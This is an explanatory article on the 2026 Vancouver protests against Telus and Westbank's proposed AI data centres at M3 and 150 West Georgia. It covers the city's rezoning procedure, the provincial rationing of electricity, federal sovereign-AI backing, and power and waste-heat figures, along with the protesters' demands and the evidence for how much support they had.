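# The Vancouver protests against proposed AI data centres, May to December 2026

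## What an AI data centre is, and how Vancouver decides whether one may be built

No AI Vancouver, a residents' group, called a protest for Sunday 26 July 2026 against two AI data centres that the telecommunications company Telus and the property developer Westbank wanted to open in Vancouver, British Columbia. It was to be the third large demonstration in three months, and Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* predicted that hundreds of people would attend. The organisers wanted city council to pause the biggest data centres until council had rules for them.

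Telus is one of Canada's big phone and internet companies and has its head office in downtown Vancouver. Westbank, also a Vancouver firm, mostly builds condominium and office towers. Westbank applied to the city for permission.

### What is inside

A data centre is a building full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. An ordinary one stores files and runs websites and business software. An AI data centre trains and runs AI models, and Telus calls its own "AI factories". The two kinds use quite different machinery. *Steel, concrete, and code*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, describes the difference between them as slight, which may be fair as a description of what customers get.

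Most of the machinery is graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw video-game images, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, and running it means using those numbers to calculate a response to each user's request. Both involve a vast amount of multiplication and addition, which GPUs do well but which takes a lot of electricity in a small space. A cabinet of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 5 to 15 for a cabinet of ordinary servers. The building also has to hold transformers, backup power and cooling equipment.

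This is why the industry gives a data centre's size in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, more often than in floor area. According to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre*, available power and cooling largely determine how much computing equipment a site can run. For M3, a former office building and the smaller of the two Vancouver sites, Telus planned 13,000 GPUs and 26 MW, or 2 kilowatts per GPU, about what a portable heater uses. BetaKit describes the sites as "generating" this power, but they consume it. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so total energy use depends on how long the machines run. Running at 26 MW continuously for a year would use about 228 gigawatt-hours.

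Megawatt figures for the same building sometimes differ, perhaps because the lower one covers only the computers or the higher one leaves room to grow. The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), planning staff's report to council on M3, gives an anticipated load of up to 40 MW.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A chip computes by filling and emptying billions of microscopic stores of electric charge. Charging one with capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes *CV*² of energy from the power supply. Half of that turns to heat in the circuit during charging, and the other half turns to heat when the charge drains away. The results leave the building as pulses of light in fibre-optic cables, which carry away a negligible amount of energy. Fans, pumps and transformers also give off heat. A data centre drawing 26 MW therefore gives off nearly 26 MW of heat.

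Air does not easily carry that much heat away from tightly packed chips. Telus instead planned a closed-loop, direct-to-chip system, in which liquid circulates through sealed pipes and picks up heat at the chip. That heat must then be released outdoors or sent to someone who can use it. In Vancouver, it could go to the False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility, a city-owned network that supplies hot water and space heating to buildings in Mount Pleasant, where M3 stands, and in two nearby districts.

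### Who decides what

The *Vancouver Charter* (1953), a British Columbia statute, lets Vancouver's council divide the city into zones and regulate the use of land and buildings in each, along with matters such as height and floor area. Much of what residents dislike about a data centre falls outside these powers. When people wrote to the city about strain on the power grid, planning staff replied that BC Hydro oversees the supply and price of electricity. Staff also responded to objections about the organisations that might rent the computers, saying that the city has no policy on local businesses with contentious clients.

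BC Hydro, the provincially owned electricity utility, has a legal duty to serve any customer who meets its conditions. It still serves most industries on a first-come, first-served basis, but in November 2025 the province passed Bill 31, which lets it ration power to data centres. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) requires data centre projects of 10 MW or more to compete for a fixed supply of 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres over two years. Projects already far along in BC Hydro's queue, because the developer had signed a study agreement or paid a design deposit, are exempt. The province justified the rules by saying that data centre developers often want a lot of power quickly, and that their projects bring limited benefits compared with electrifying mines or gas production.

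According to the law firm BLG (2026), BC Hydro chooses among the applicants based on cost-effectiveness for the utility, economic and community benefits, data sovereignty, benefits to First Nations and environmental benefits. No single project may take more than 145 MW. BLG found little provincial law specific to data centres beyond the rules on electricity, so much depends on municipal zoning.

The first contest opened early in 2026. According to BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections*, applicants had until 9 March to file, with a financial deposit. BC Hydro then screened them and studied what connecting each remaining applicant would involve. After seeing the study, an applicant could revise its bid price and the amount of curtailment it would accept (how far the utility could cut its supply when power was short). BC Hydro aimed to announce results in mid-September. The published steps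 give residents no opportunity to speak. The ministry met 29 First Nations, 34 local governments and 33 companies and other industry bodies while designing the framework.

The federal government does not vote on the zoning or allocate BC Hydro power. It wants "sovereign" computing capacity, located in Canada and under Canadian control, so that sensitive data do not depend on foreign providers. In *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, it invited proposals for projects of more than 100 MW between 15 January and 15 February 2026, and promised to sign non-binding memoranda of understanding with the most promising. When the Government of Canada (2026) announced on 11 May that it was advancing the Telus project, it said it had not yet committed or paid out any money.

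Federal backing still carries political weight. In September, MacPherson reported in *No Public Input on Ottawa's Public Input Principles for Data Centre Development* (2026) that the federal government was urging developers to consult communities early and openly, but had drafted these principles without directly consulting the public.

### From application to permit

A developer needs a rezoning when the existing zoning does not allow the use it plans. M3 stands in an industrial zone called I-1A, which does not allow data centres. Westbank therefore applied for a custom zone for the site, which the City of Vancouver's *Rezoning* page calls a Comprehensive Development district, or CD-1. Council decides every rezoning application.

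To apply, the developer files its drawings and documents and pays a fee. A developer whose proposal departs significantly from city policy must first make a formal enquiry, so that staff can raise problems early. The enquiry is optional for other proposals.

During staff review, planners check the proposal against city policy and draft the conditions they would attach to an approval. Residents also get their first chance to comment at this stage. The City of Vancouver's *Development Approval Procedure By-law (DAP)*, a set of answers to common questions, lists the usual methods: a web page with a comment form, a sign on the site, postcards to the surrounding neighbourhood and a question period with city staff, usually online.

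The web page for M3 went up on 12 December 2025. The sign and about 2,900 postcards followed in January, and the question period ran for two weeks. By mid-June 2026 the city had received about 579 submissions. Of the 289 sent through the comment form, 275 opposed the project and 3 supported it. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure opinion across Vancouver, but planners rarely see such one-sided results on a contested project. A common worry among those who wrote was that there might be no public hearing.

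**Referral.** That worry had a basis in law. Once staff finish their review they send council a report, and council votes on whether to refer the application to a public hearing. A vote to refer does not approve the project. Until recently nearly every rezoning went this way, and the City of Vancouver's step-by-step guide for applicants still describes a hearing as compulsory. The province changed the rules in 2024, mainly to speed up housing. What happens now depends on the official development plan, the city's map and policies for future land use:

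- If a proposal conflicts with the plan, council must hold a hearing.
- If it fits the plan and at least half the floor area is housing, council must not hold one.
- If it fits the plan but is mostly something other than housing, council may choose.

M3 came under the last rule because of how the city's by-law defines data centres. The by-law has no separate category for AI. It classes any data centre as "bulk data storage", a form of transportation and storage, which makes it an industrial use. M3 is on industrial land, so staff judged the proposal consistent with the plan.

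On 31 March 2026, council adopted the City of Vancouver's *Vancouver Official Development Plan* (2026), the first to cover the whole city. Before that, area plans covered only about 6 per cent of Vancouver's land, and a proposal outside them needed a hearing. The city had received Westbank's drawings in September 2025, under the old arrangement. Staff noted that council could decide the matter at an ordinary meeting, but recommended a hearing because so many people had written in.

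The choice matters to residents because at an ordinary meeting they can send written comments on any item but speak only on some. The City of Vancouver's *Sign up to speak at a Council meeting or hearing* page tells them to check the agenda for which ones, and its notices for meetings in November 2026 set a limit of three minutes per speaker.

**Public hearing.** Under the Charter, council must hear everyone who considers themselves affected by the proposed by-law, and it must publish notice of the hearing one to two weeks ahead. According to a 2024 guide by the advocacy group Women Transforming Cities, speakers get five minutes each, or eight if they represent a group of four or more. They can sign up until the chair closes the speakers list, and people can submit written comments and petitions for up to 15 minutes after that.

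The number of speakers isn't capped, so a controversial hearing can run long. Storeys, a real-estate news site, describes a 2025 hearing on another Westbank project, the redevelopment of a supermarket site at Commercial Drive and Broadway. More than 900 people sent written comments, and after about four hours of speakers, council had to continue the hearing on a night almost four weeks later.

**Council's vote.** After the hearing, council may approve the proposal, change it in response to what people said, or turn it down. Storeys cites a report by Renovate the Public Hearing, a project at Simon Fraser University, which found that 92 per cent of items that reach a hearing are approved. That figure leaves out some of the weakest proposals, which never reach a hearing because staff can make applicants revise or withdraw proposals that conflict with the plan.

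A yes vote is approval "in principle". The new zoning takes effect only when council later enacts the by-law, after the developer has met certain conditions. The staff report on M3 states that approval gives the applicant no legal rights and does not oblige the city to enact anything.

One of the M3 conditions required Westbank to produce a study showing a workable way to deliver the building's waste heat to the city's heating network, and to pay for the equipment. If the city's head of engineering was not satisfied, the by-law could not go ahead, which could have ended the project.

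**Permits.** The developer then needs a development permit, which settles the detailed design, followed by a building permit. City officials, rather than elected councillors, make most of the decisions at this stage. Daily Hive's *Public hearings to end in Vancouver for residential-focused rezonings consistent with policies* (2025) reported that council had handed approval of a project's final design to the Director of Planning. A project can still return to council if it exceeds what its zoning allows. Westbank asked for floor space equal to 3.0 times the area of the M3 site, but staff thought the plan might need as much as 4.2 times once they counted the basement levels full of equipment. If so, Westbank would have to apply for a further amendment.

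### The parties on council

Vancouver elects a mayor and ten councillors citywide, and most of them run for local parties. ABC, the centre-right party of mayor Ken Sim, held the majority until the election of October 2026. The Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE) is an older left-wing party with a strong interest in tenants' rights. OneCity is a newer progressive party founded by former COPE members. The Greens campaign on the environment and local democracy. That election was due on 17 October, three months after the M3 application first came up for a vote.

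## The plan for two data centres in Vancouver, September 2025 to May 2026

City planners received Westbank's drawings for M3 on 4 September 2025. The building dates from 1977, and the social media company Hootsuite kept part of its head office there for more than a decade. Before the pandemic, Westbank planned to add three floors of offices on top but had since dropped the idea, according to Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026). Under the new application, the exterior would stay almost unchanged. Computers would fill the three storeys above ground and the two levels of underground parking, with a café at street level.

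Westbank seems to have started looking for a tenant well before it applied. In *Vancouver Urban Data Centre*, an undated leasing brochure, the property brokers CBRE offered space in M3 from early 2025. They described the city as supportive of data centre zoning, provided the tenant took part in the local heating network. Brokers have good reason to be optimistic about zoning, so this is weak evidence of what planners had told Westbank. CBRE offered 3 MW to begin with, 13 MW by the end of 2027 and an option on another 3 MW. Even with the option, this was well short of the 26 MW that Telus later planned. City of Vancouver planners noted in their report that Westbank had not given them detailed floor plans.

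Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, and Darren Entwistle, Telus's outgoing chief executive, announced the company's plan at its downtown head office on 11 May 2026. M3 was now one of three sites, along with a new building at 150 West Georgia Street downtown and an existing Telus data centre in Kamloops, in the province's interior. Telus was to lease the two Vancouver buildings, according to BeBeez's *Canada's Telus to expand Kamloops data center* (2026). Mayor Ken Sim spoke in support of the plan, although council had not yet voted on M3's rezoning.

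### The three sites

These were the plans as Telus presented them in May, with floor areas as BetaKit reported them:

| | Kamloops | M3 | 150 West Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Existing data centre | Converted offices | New, ten storeys |
| Floor area (sq. ft.) | 215,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| GPUs | Up to 12,500 | 13,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Power at full size | 25 MW | 26 MW | 100 MW |
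| Opening | Later in 2026 | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 2029 |
| Approval | Outside Vancouver council's control | Rezoning still under review | Data storage allowed since 2023, new design not yet submitted |

Daily Hive gives M3's size as 77,000 square feet, while BetaKit gives 100,000. CBRE's floor-by-floor estimates add up to 99,159 square feet, including 18,652 in the basement levels, and BetaKit probably rounded up that total. The city's report gives about 89,000 square feet in Westbank's application and about 125,000 counting the basement equipment, though the building wasn't getting bigger. Neither CBRE nor the city gives a figure of 77,000, so about 100,000 is the better number for the building as it stands.

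In May, Telus (2026) was promising to open by the end of the year, which was ambitious because the project still needed a council vote, an enacted by-law, a development permit and a building permit. Hemmadi (2026), a reporter for the business news site The Logic, wrote in *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C* that M3 would start adding its 26 MW in the fourth quarter of 2027, when CBRE also expected the larger power supply to arrive. Both dates could be right if Telus meant to open with the few megawatts already available and expand a year later, but Telus did not describe the plan that way.

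The downtown site at **150 West Georgia**, beside BC Place Stadium, has had three designs. Council approved a 17-storey office tower there in October 2020. Demand for offices then collapsed, and by 2025 Westbank was considering a 48-storey tower with a hotel, homes and a data centre in its base. Early in 2026 the plan became a ten-storey building for AI computing alone. Only a six-storey entertainment pavilion remains from the original design.

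The change from a stalled office project to an AI data centre had a lot to do with money. Allied Properties, a real estate investment trust, had lent Westbank money against the site. Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot* reported that Allied had extended the loan to the end of 2026 and expected to get about $125 million back that December. To repay part of the loan, Allied and Westbank wanted to sell most of the site to a Canadian operator and keep a minority share.

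Telus's documents described the downtown site as having the municipal approval it needed, which was true only of the site's permitted use. In 2023 the site's owner, the heating company Creative Energy, applied to add bulk data storage to the uses allowed in the commercial building that council had already approved. The Tyee (2026) found that six people commented online and that the public hearing, on 28 September 2023, drew one written submission, in favour. Council passed the rezoning, which made the use legal, but the hearing did not consider a 100 MW building full of AI chips. By late July 2026 Westbank had still not filed an application for the new design.

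A Westbank spokesperson nevertheless told BetaKit that both projects had gone through "extensive public consultation in the course of their rezoning". The downtown consultation drew seven responses, which is hard to call extensive. M3 drew hundreds of comments, but its rezoning was unfinished. The spokesperson also argued that both sites were underused, that no housing or farmland would be lost, and that M3 already contained a data centre. The last claim may have some basis, since CBRE's brochure mentions past data centre use by a major Canadian bank, though the current zoning does not allow data centres.

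### Adding up the power

The three sites' maximum loads add up to 151 MW, which fits Telus's target of more than 150 MW by 2032. The chip counts match less closely, since the sites' figures add up to at least 75,500 and Telus spoke of "over 60,000".

A third set of numbers comes from The Globe and Mail. Galea and Castaldo (2026), in *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres*, reported that Telus would equip the two Vancouver sites with some 63,000 Nvidia chips and draw up to 163 MW. Dividing one by the other gives

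163,000 kW ÷ 63,000 chips ≈ 2.6 kW per chip.

This is well above what the chip itself uses. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU, one of the types Telus planned to install, draws roughly 1 to 1.2 kW at full load. The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, networking, cooling pumps and losses in converting power.

The estimate of 2.6 kW per chip may be a little high. M3 and 150 West Georgia together account for 63,000 chips, but their listed loads add up to 126 MW, or 2 kW per chip. The 163 MW figure might also include Kamloops, which would bring the total to 75,500 chips and the load to about 2.2 kW per chip. Or it might allow for later chips that use more power. The published figures support only a range of 2 to 2.6 kW per chip.

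Telus had secured only part of this power, an initial 85 MW from BC Hydro. Telus's announcement ties the 85 MW to all three sites, and Hemmadi reads it the same way. Some press reports assigned the whole amount to Kamloops, but that site could use at most 25 MW. Allied had told its investors that BC Hydro would supply 39 MW to 150 West Georgia, with "a clear path" to 50 MW and the potential to reach 100. A plausible guess is that Kamloops would take its full 25 MW and the downtown site 39 MW, leaving 21 MW for M3, slightly less than its planned 26 MW. Telus did not explain where the other 65 MW or more would come from.

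### What Ottawa agreed to

The federal programme, Enabling Large-Scale Sovereign AI Data Centres, had a threshold of 100 MW. Telus's three sites passed it together, but none clearly did so alone, which may be one reason Telus presented them as a "cluster". Applicants filled in a form on their project's economic benefit, Indigenous participation, sovereignty, energy, performance, readiness and cost. The Government of Canada promised to favour projects with a clear path to completion, low environmental impact and many Canadian suppliers. It also told applicants that it would use AI to help summarise their proposals. Solomon said the government received 160 proposals. Telus's was the first it announced.

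The non-binding memorandum of understanding on offer commits the two sides only to explore "mechanisms" for getting a data centre built. It does not oblige the government to pay for anything. Months earlier, in January, the law firm Torys pointed out in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) that Ottawa had given few details of how a memorandum would lead to support.

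Hemmadi described two forms the support could take. The government could buy computing capacity for its own use, which would give Telus a reliable customer, or it could draw on the Strategic Response Fund, a federal fund that can also help pay for AI infrastructure. The government had already awarded the Canadian AI company Cohere $240 million to buy processing power from a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Neither Telus nor the government disclosed an amount or terms in May. According to Galea and Castaldo, Entwistle and Solomon said they had signed a memorandum, but its terms were not final in November, when Telus left the Vancouver projects.

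Neither of two large federal sums reported in 2026 was a grant to Telus. *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026), a Canadian Press story carried by rdnewsnow, mentioned a federal commitment of $2 billion over five years to large sovereign data centres. That funding starts in the 2024–25 financial year, before the programme that selected Telus existed. DLA Piper's *Government of Canada launches call for proposals* (2026) mentions $925.6 million over five years from the 2025 federal budget. That money is for public computing infrastructure, whereas Telus's project was commercial.

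The federal Conservatives wanted even less government involvement. Ben Lobb, their AI critic, dismissed the event as "photo ops" and said that data centres needed the government to "get out of the way" by repealing laws and taxes that blocked projects.

### The case for the project

Telus first argued that there was demand for more AI computing. Its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, opened in September 2025 and had sold all of its capacity by May 2026. Entwistle took this as proof that Canadian companies, researchers and governments wanted AI computing in Canada. It is some evidence of that, but Rimouski began with only 500 GPUs, and the new network would have more than 60,000. Telus's better argument was that it could build in stages and add chips as customers appeared. M3 was to grow over two years and the whole network over six.

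The political case for the data centres was about sovereignty. Solomon wanted infrastructure that would operate under Canadian law, "free from the coercion of others". Storing data in Canada is not enough to ensure this, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is held in another country. A Canadian-owned operator is harder to compel, though one that does business in the United States may still be subject to such orders. Telus promised that Canadian teams would handle management, technical support and security incidents.

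Avi Lewis, leader of the federal New Democratic Party, objected that Telus relied on American firms such as Google Cloud to move and store data, and called for a pause on new AI data centres until there were federal rules. How much his objection matters depends on whether customers' data at the new sites would pass through those firms. Telus described the service as "owned, operated, and governed entirely within Canada", which, if accurate, answers him on that point.

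The chips are a bigger gap, because they would come from Nvidia, an American company, and a data centre needs new ones every few years to stay competitive. Owning the machines protects Telus from losing access to a rented service, but Nvidia could still stop selling replacements, or the US government could forbid the sale. Solomon did not promise full independence. He said that "sovereignty is not solitude" and that Canadians would go on using foreign services such as ChatGPT.

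Supporters also pointed to British Columbia's electricity. BC Hydro generates most of it from dams, and Telus expected 98 per cent of the sites' supply to be renewable. The electricity is also cheap by industry standards. CBRE quoted 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for M3, at which running 26 MW all year would cost about $18 million. Ravi Kahlon, the provincial jobs minister, said the project was a good use of scarce clean power because it would keep data in Canada and support local companies. Telus forecast $9 billion in economic value, more than 1,000 construction jobs and 525 permanent jobs, but opponents soon disputed these figures.

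Sim's reason for putting the computers in the middle of Vancouver was latency, the delay between sending a request and getting a reply. Sim said future AI applications would need delays so short that "only urban infrastructure" could provide them. The gain looks small. Kamloops is about 350 kilometres away by road, and sending a signal there and back through optical fibre would add around 3.5 milliseconds. A chatbot often takes several tenths of a second to start its answer. A few milliseconds could matter for uses such as controlling machinery, but Sim gave no such example in the announcement.

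### Heating buildings with the waste heat

Selling heat is a much better reason to build in the city. Data can travel hundreds of kilometres almost for free, but hot water and steam need insulated pipes that are expensive to lay and lose heat along the way. A data centre can therefore only sell its heat to nearby buildings.

Creative Energy's steam plant occupies the 150 West Georgia site and heats more than 200 downtown buildings through 14 kilometres of underground pipe. The data centre would sit on top of a new, larger plant, under construction since 2023. The cooling system would deliver the chips' heat to the plant, which would need less energy from other sources to make steam. M3's heat would go to the city's separate hot-water network in Mount Pleasant.

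The difficulty is temperature. Liquid usually leaves a rack of AI chips at something like 40 to 60°C, since hotter chips become unreliable, while steam at ordinary pressure is at least 100°C. Heat does not flow from a cooler liquid to a hotter one without help. The plant can use the warm liquid to preheat water for its boilers, or it can use a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator and spends electricity to move heat to a higher temperature. The heat that comes out is the heat taken in plus the electricity spent:

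Q_out = Q_in + W.

A heat pump's coefficient of performance is the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses. If M3 gave off 26 MW of heat and its heat pumps had a coefficient of 3, they would use 13 MW of electricity to deliver 39 MW of heat. Making steam requires a larger temperature increase, which lowers the coefficient and raises the electricity bill. Telus did not publish temperatures or a coefficient for either site.

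BC Hydro had planned a new underground power line to the downtown site so that Creative Energy could run electric boilers and burn less natural gas. The data centre would also draw on that line. Electricity intended for the boilers would first power computer chips, and the heat from the chips would then go to the steam plant. This is roughly what Ian Gillespie, Westbank's founder, meant by "using every electron twice". Telus estimated that the recovered heat would be enough to heat the equivalent of 150,000 homes. It also promised to use 80 per cent less energy for cooling and 90 per cent less water than traditional data centres, partly by using recycled water from the stadium. Opponents later questioned most of these figures.

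A data centre gives off heat all year, but buildings need much less of it in July than in January. City planners later took this into account in their draft conditions for M3, which required Westbank to offer the heat to the city's network whenever the network could take it, and to release only the rest by other means. The equipment had to be working before anyone could occupy the building, and the obligation would last as long as the data centre did. Westbank could not recover the cost of the equipment through heating rates. These strict terms made an opening at the end of 2026 even less likely.

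### The financial risk

Neither Telus nor the government disclosed the project's cost. When reporters raised the financial risk at the May announcement, Solomon immediately acknowledged it. "We shouldn't sugar-coat it," the minister said. "Of course there's financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars." Solomon argued that any country that builds things takes risks, and that Canada would fall behind if it refused to bet on its own companies. But the minister said this should not come at the expense of "our values, sustainability".

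That is an argument for taking some risk, but it doesn't help much in judging this one, which depended a good deal on Telus's business model. Its rival Bell rents out its new AI data centres to specialised computing firms such as CoreWeave and Cerebras. Telus planned to buy the chips itself and sell time on them, which could earn more but meant that it would own the hardware. Some analysts told The Globe and Mail that this was costly and that the chips could soon be out of date.

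## The first two protests, May and June 2026

Twelve days after Telus announced its plan, hundreds of people marched through downtown Vancouver to oppose it. Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old student, called the march with a friend, Mary Easton. "If no one else was going to do it, someone had to," LaRocque told Fishman (2026) for *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver*. He had followed disputes over data centres in the United States but had never been to a protest, according to Vancity Lookout's *In cities across Canada, hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre*. The two put up posters and advertised the march on Instagram.

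The group first called itself No AI Data Centres in Vancouver, but by June it was using the name No AI Vancouver. In August LaRocque put its team at 300 to 400 people, a figure that probably includes occasional helpers as well as regular organisers. Guerric Haché, 36, was a regular organiser who often spoke to the press.

The city had posted Westbank's application for M3 in December, but nobody marched until late May. Many residents told Vancity Lookout that they had not realised M3 would be an AI data centre until Telus and the federal government said so. Haché complained that the city's early materials, which used the zoning term "bulk data storage", were "very short and kind of vague". The city replied that details such as noise, cooling and electricity demand usually come later, with the development permit. That describes the procedure accurately, but it also means that the city asked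 for comments before most people could tell what Westbank was proposing.

Some people had objected to the project during the two-week comment period early in the year, as one Mount Pleasant resident reminded the City of Vancouver in July. LaRocque and Easton gave people who already disliked the project a way to protest, and the May announcement drew many who had not heard of it before.

### Two marches to City Hall

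The first march took place on Saturday 23 May. People made posters in Victory Square in the morning, met at Waterfront Station, and walked down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island. They then went to City Hall, where LaRocque spoke along with Emily Lowan, leader of the provincial Green Party, and Solomon Yi-Kieran, a COPE candidate for city council. CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026) describes signs about water use, corporate interests and "AI slop", a term for low-quality material made with AI. The North Star's *Protesters oppose new data centres in Vancouver* (2026) lists "Fund people not AI" and "Evict Ken Sim" among the chants.

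Telus contacted Daily Hive within hours to defend the project. Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026) reported that the company repeated its promises about renewable power, water and waste heat. Telus did not address the complaint that nobody had asked residents.

The second march, on Saturday 27 June, went from the Vancouver Art Gallery over the Cambie Bridge to City Hall. The organisers had planned to start at Waterfront Station and pass the downtown site. Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* again listed Lowan and Yi-Kieran as speakers, along with Stephanie Allen, COPE's candidate for mayor, and Eddy Pedreira, a digital artist and union representative. Between the two marches, Metro Vancouver tightened its water restrictions from stage 2, which already bans all lawn watering, to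 stage 3. The timing helped the campaign, because people were hearing about a new industrial user of water when they could not water their own lawns.

According to BTW Media's *Hundreds march against Telus AI data centres in Vancouver*, the June marchers wanted Telus and the federal government to halt their partnership. LaRocque asked for construction to stop until people better understood the long-term environmental, electrical and financial effects.

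In July, Haché told Daily Hive that the organisers estimated turnout at 500 to 700 people in May and 1,000 to 1,200 in June. Press figures are similar. Phan Nay (2026), in *Vancouver's Growing Anti-AI Movement*, put the crowds at about 500 and nearly 1,000. CP24 reported that the May crowd "appeared to number in the hundreds", and Daily Hive gave an estimate of 750 without saying who made it. Vancouver police had promised to monitor the May march but do not seem to have published a count. The June march was clearly bigger, though it may have been double the size of the first or only a third larger.

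### Who joined, and why

People who lived near M3 worried about noise, heat and water. Measurements can largely settle these concerns. Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks east of the building, said many neighbours have no air conditioning and keep their windows open in summer. Another Mount Pleasant resident, who works in tech, would not give Vancity Lookout their name, fearing that employers might penalise people who criticise AI in public.

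The crowd in May was young, and many came because they were worried about jobs. James Choi, a recent college graduate, told The North Star that AI would "eliminate the entry-level positions" and widen the gap between rich and poor. Others mentioned surveillance and a decline in human creativity. Telus was easy to criticize over jobs because earlier in the year it had offered voluntary severance to 700 employees as part of a longer plan to reduce its Canadian workforce.

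Artists also objected to the use of their work to train AI models. Companies train the models on huge collections of text, images and film, often without asking the people who made them, and the models can then produce competing work. No AI Vancouver put this complaint first in its statement before the June march, ahead of electricity and water, and called the practice "blatant theft". Vancouver has a large animation and film industry. Pedreira is president of the Canadian Animation Guild, the animation workers' union, and had fought for protections against AI at work. On 8 July Pedreira told more than 100 people at the Russian Hall in East Vancouver that AI was "not inevitable" and that workers could stop it.

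Some parents became concerned about AI through their children's schools. Late in the spring, Vancouver students aged 13 and over received accounts for Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. Hyslop (2026) explains in *Where Do Vancouver Parties Stand on AI?* that the elected school trustees could question the plan but not vote on it, because the district treated it as an operational matter for staff. A group called Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES) wanted a one-year pause. The school accounts were unrelated to Telus's buildings, but the parents similarly complained that officials had brought in AI before the public had much chance to object. No AI Vancouver later invited PACES parents to speak at its third protest.

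Some people objected to AI itself. "I hate AI," one marcher told Phan Nay in June. "There's nothing good about it." Several people who wrote to council in July felt much the same. One wrote that "nobody wants or needs" AI, and another called it a bubble about to burst. Mairin Loewen, a policy researcher quoted in The Breach's *Inside the rising country-wide movement against AI data centres*, thinks data centres have become "an avatar for Canadians' distrust of AI broadly".

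Stopping two buildings would do little about most of these wider complaints. A Vancouver studio could replace an animator with a model running in Oregon, a school can use a chatbot hosted elsewhere, and companies can copy artists' work for training wherever they keep their chips. The protesters' best answer is that a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that needs local permission, so residents who have no vote on how a company trains its models can still put pressure on the council that has to approve the building. If enough cities refused, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, although two sites in Vancouver could make only a tiny difference.

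The organisers described their support as politically broad. Alex Carson, a member of No AI Vancouver, said people "across the political spectrum" saw a threat to humanity, and Haché reported almost no negative feedback. The marchers may have held a broad range of political views, but nobody surveyed them. The politicians on the platform in May and June, however, came from the Greens and COPE.

### No data centres, or none until there are rules

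LaRocque started with the strictest position, telling CBC after the first march, "We should just not have any data centres in Canada, period" (quoted in iPhone in Canada's *New Telus AI Data Centres Are Sparking Protests in Vancouver*, 2026). Taken literally, that would rule out the computers that run Canadian banks and hospitals as well as those that run chatbots. By the end of June, he was asking for a halt until the effects were better understood. In July, Haché wanted council to pause "hyperscale" data centres until it had rules covering their impacts, democratic participation and benefits to the community.

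Protesters who wanted a pause and those who wanted no data centres at all could march together while the city had no rules. If the city wrote rules and Telus met them, the first group would have to accept the data centres or ask for stricter rules, while the second would go on opposing them. The letters to council include both positions and some mixtures. One writer listed job losses, cheating in schools and "AI-induced psychosis", which sounds like a case against AI altogether, but asked only for a pause until governments had passed laws to limit the harm. Others mostly objected to the location and wanted housing on the site instead.

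The Council of Canadians, an advocacy group that campaigns against many of these projects, uses "hyperscale" for data centres above 50 MW. The downtown site, at 100 MW, would qualify, but M3 would not, since Telus puts it at 26 MW and the city at up to 40 MW. Under that definition, a pause on hyperscale data centres would not have covered M3, the only one of the two with an application before council. Haché is very unlikely to have intended that, and may have been treating the two sites as one project, as Telus did when it presented its "cluster" to Ottawa.

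### What the petition can show

No AI Vancouver also promoted an online petition to stop the "Vancouver AI Data Centre". It had just over 1,400 signatures the day before the first march, according to Daily Hive's *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026). A month later it had nearly 14,000, and by 23 July more than 17,000. It gained about 400 signatures a day in the month after the first march and about 100 a day in the following month. Most signatures came before the second march.

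The petition is on Change.org, where anyone with an email address can sign from anywhere in the world. The campaign reached a lot of people quickly, but it is unclear from the total how many of them live in Vancouver. The city had about 660,000 residents at the 2021 census, so even if every signature had come from a different resident, only about 2.6 per cent of them would have signed. The views of the other 97 per cent can't be inferred from the petition, because people who disagreed or didn't mind had no way to record that on it.

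Letters to council are slightly better evidence of where opponents lived, because the city lists each writer's neighbourhood. Of the first 22 objections in the file that begins on 15 July, nine came from Mount Pleasant and ten from elsewhere in Vancouver. One came from a Burnaby resident who worked next door to M3, and two gave no neighbourhood. Like the petition's signers, these writers are not a random sample, but their letters show that much of the opposition was local.

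In a national Angus Reid poll, 68 per cent of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home, according to CTV News' *Reflexive and honest analyst says AI data centre backlash reflects public concerns*. That suggests the marchers were not a fringe. But people often oppose large buildings near their homes, and Angus Reid's question left out M3's heat recovery and its location in an existing building.

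COPE's separate petition for a moratorium had more than 8,000 signatures by 10 July. Adding the two totals would count some people twice.

### The first calls for a moratorium

On 13 May, two days after the Telus announcement and before the first protest, Lowan called for a moratorium on AI data centres in the province until their "environmental, health, and data risks" were "understood and regulated". Lowan was speaking at a technology conference in Vancouver. In the BC Green Party's *Emily Lowan Calls for Moratorium on AI Data Centres* (2026), Lowan attacked the government's approach as "build-first, regulate-later". On 15 May, Lowan repeated the demand in Nanaimo, on Vancouver Island, beside two city councillors who had voted against a data centre there, according to the BC Green Party's *Emily Lowan Supports Opposition to Nanaimo Data Centre* (2026).

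In August Yi-Kieran told Fishman that COPE was "the first party that started calling for a moratorium". That is plausible among Vancouver's municipal parties but looks doubtful among all parties, since COPE would have had to call for one within two days of the announcement to do so before the provincial Greens. The Green Party of Vancouver, which is separate from Lowan's provincial party, still had no official position in August.

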